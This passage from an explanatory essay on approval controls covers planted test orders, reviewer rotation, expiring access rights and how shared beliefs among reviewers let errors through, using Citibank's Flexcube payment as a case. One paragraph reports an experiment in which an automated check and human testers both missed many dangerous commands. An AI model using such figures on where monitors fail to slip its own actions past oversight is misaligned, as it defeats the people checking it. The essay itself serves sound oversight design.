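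Someone has to make sure that a planted order never reaches a supplier, even if the buyer approves it. Buyers should know that tests take place, though not when, and a single miss should not count against anyone. The tests can also show what an approver relies on. To learn whether the plant manager judges urgent orders himself, Northmere could plant one that the scheduler has confirmed, but at double the usual price. If he approves several of these, he is probably relying on the scheduler to check the price too, which she has never claimed to do.

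Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second look and rotating reviewers. Flagging takes little effort. Rotation suits small orders, which any buyer can judge, but on urgent orders it could replace a reviewer who knows the production lines with one who doesn't.

Software can check for job changes without anyone having to judge how attentive approvers were. It can compare each approval with the delegation schedule and staff directory for that date, and list approvals from people who had moved, left or only been standing in for a colleague. If the Canadian employment department had done this for all its pay approvals, it would not have had to estimate the error rate from a sample.

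Renewal can easily become another empty approval. If the finance director receives a list of 300 rights every six months with a single button to confirm them all, she will probably press it. Letting unused rights expire automatically would help, as would showing her how often each remaining right was used and how many planted errors its holder caught.

### Three reviewers with one belief

If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of errors.

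Now suppose that a tenth of all errors result from a mistaken belief the three share, so that none of them can catch those. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, which means missing about 22% of the other errors. The share that gets past all three is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.11,

or 11%, about four times as high as before. More reviewers with the same belief could never bring it below 10%. For the type of error that Citibank's employees made, the three of them provided no more protection than one.

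People and software can also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, but would have caught about 16 (13.6%) if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's. Some of the commands were probably harder for both to recognize.

Planted errors might not have exposed the problem at Citibank. Anyone who shared the approvers' belief about the "principal" field would have had no reason to plant a payment with the other two fields empty, and would have marked such a payment as correct. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have agreed with the other three.

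As with Northmere's payment bots, a useful additional check would have needed different information. Software could have compared the total about to leave the bank with the interest due and stopped the payment, which was about 115 times too large, without anyone needing to understand Flexcube's fields.
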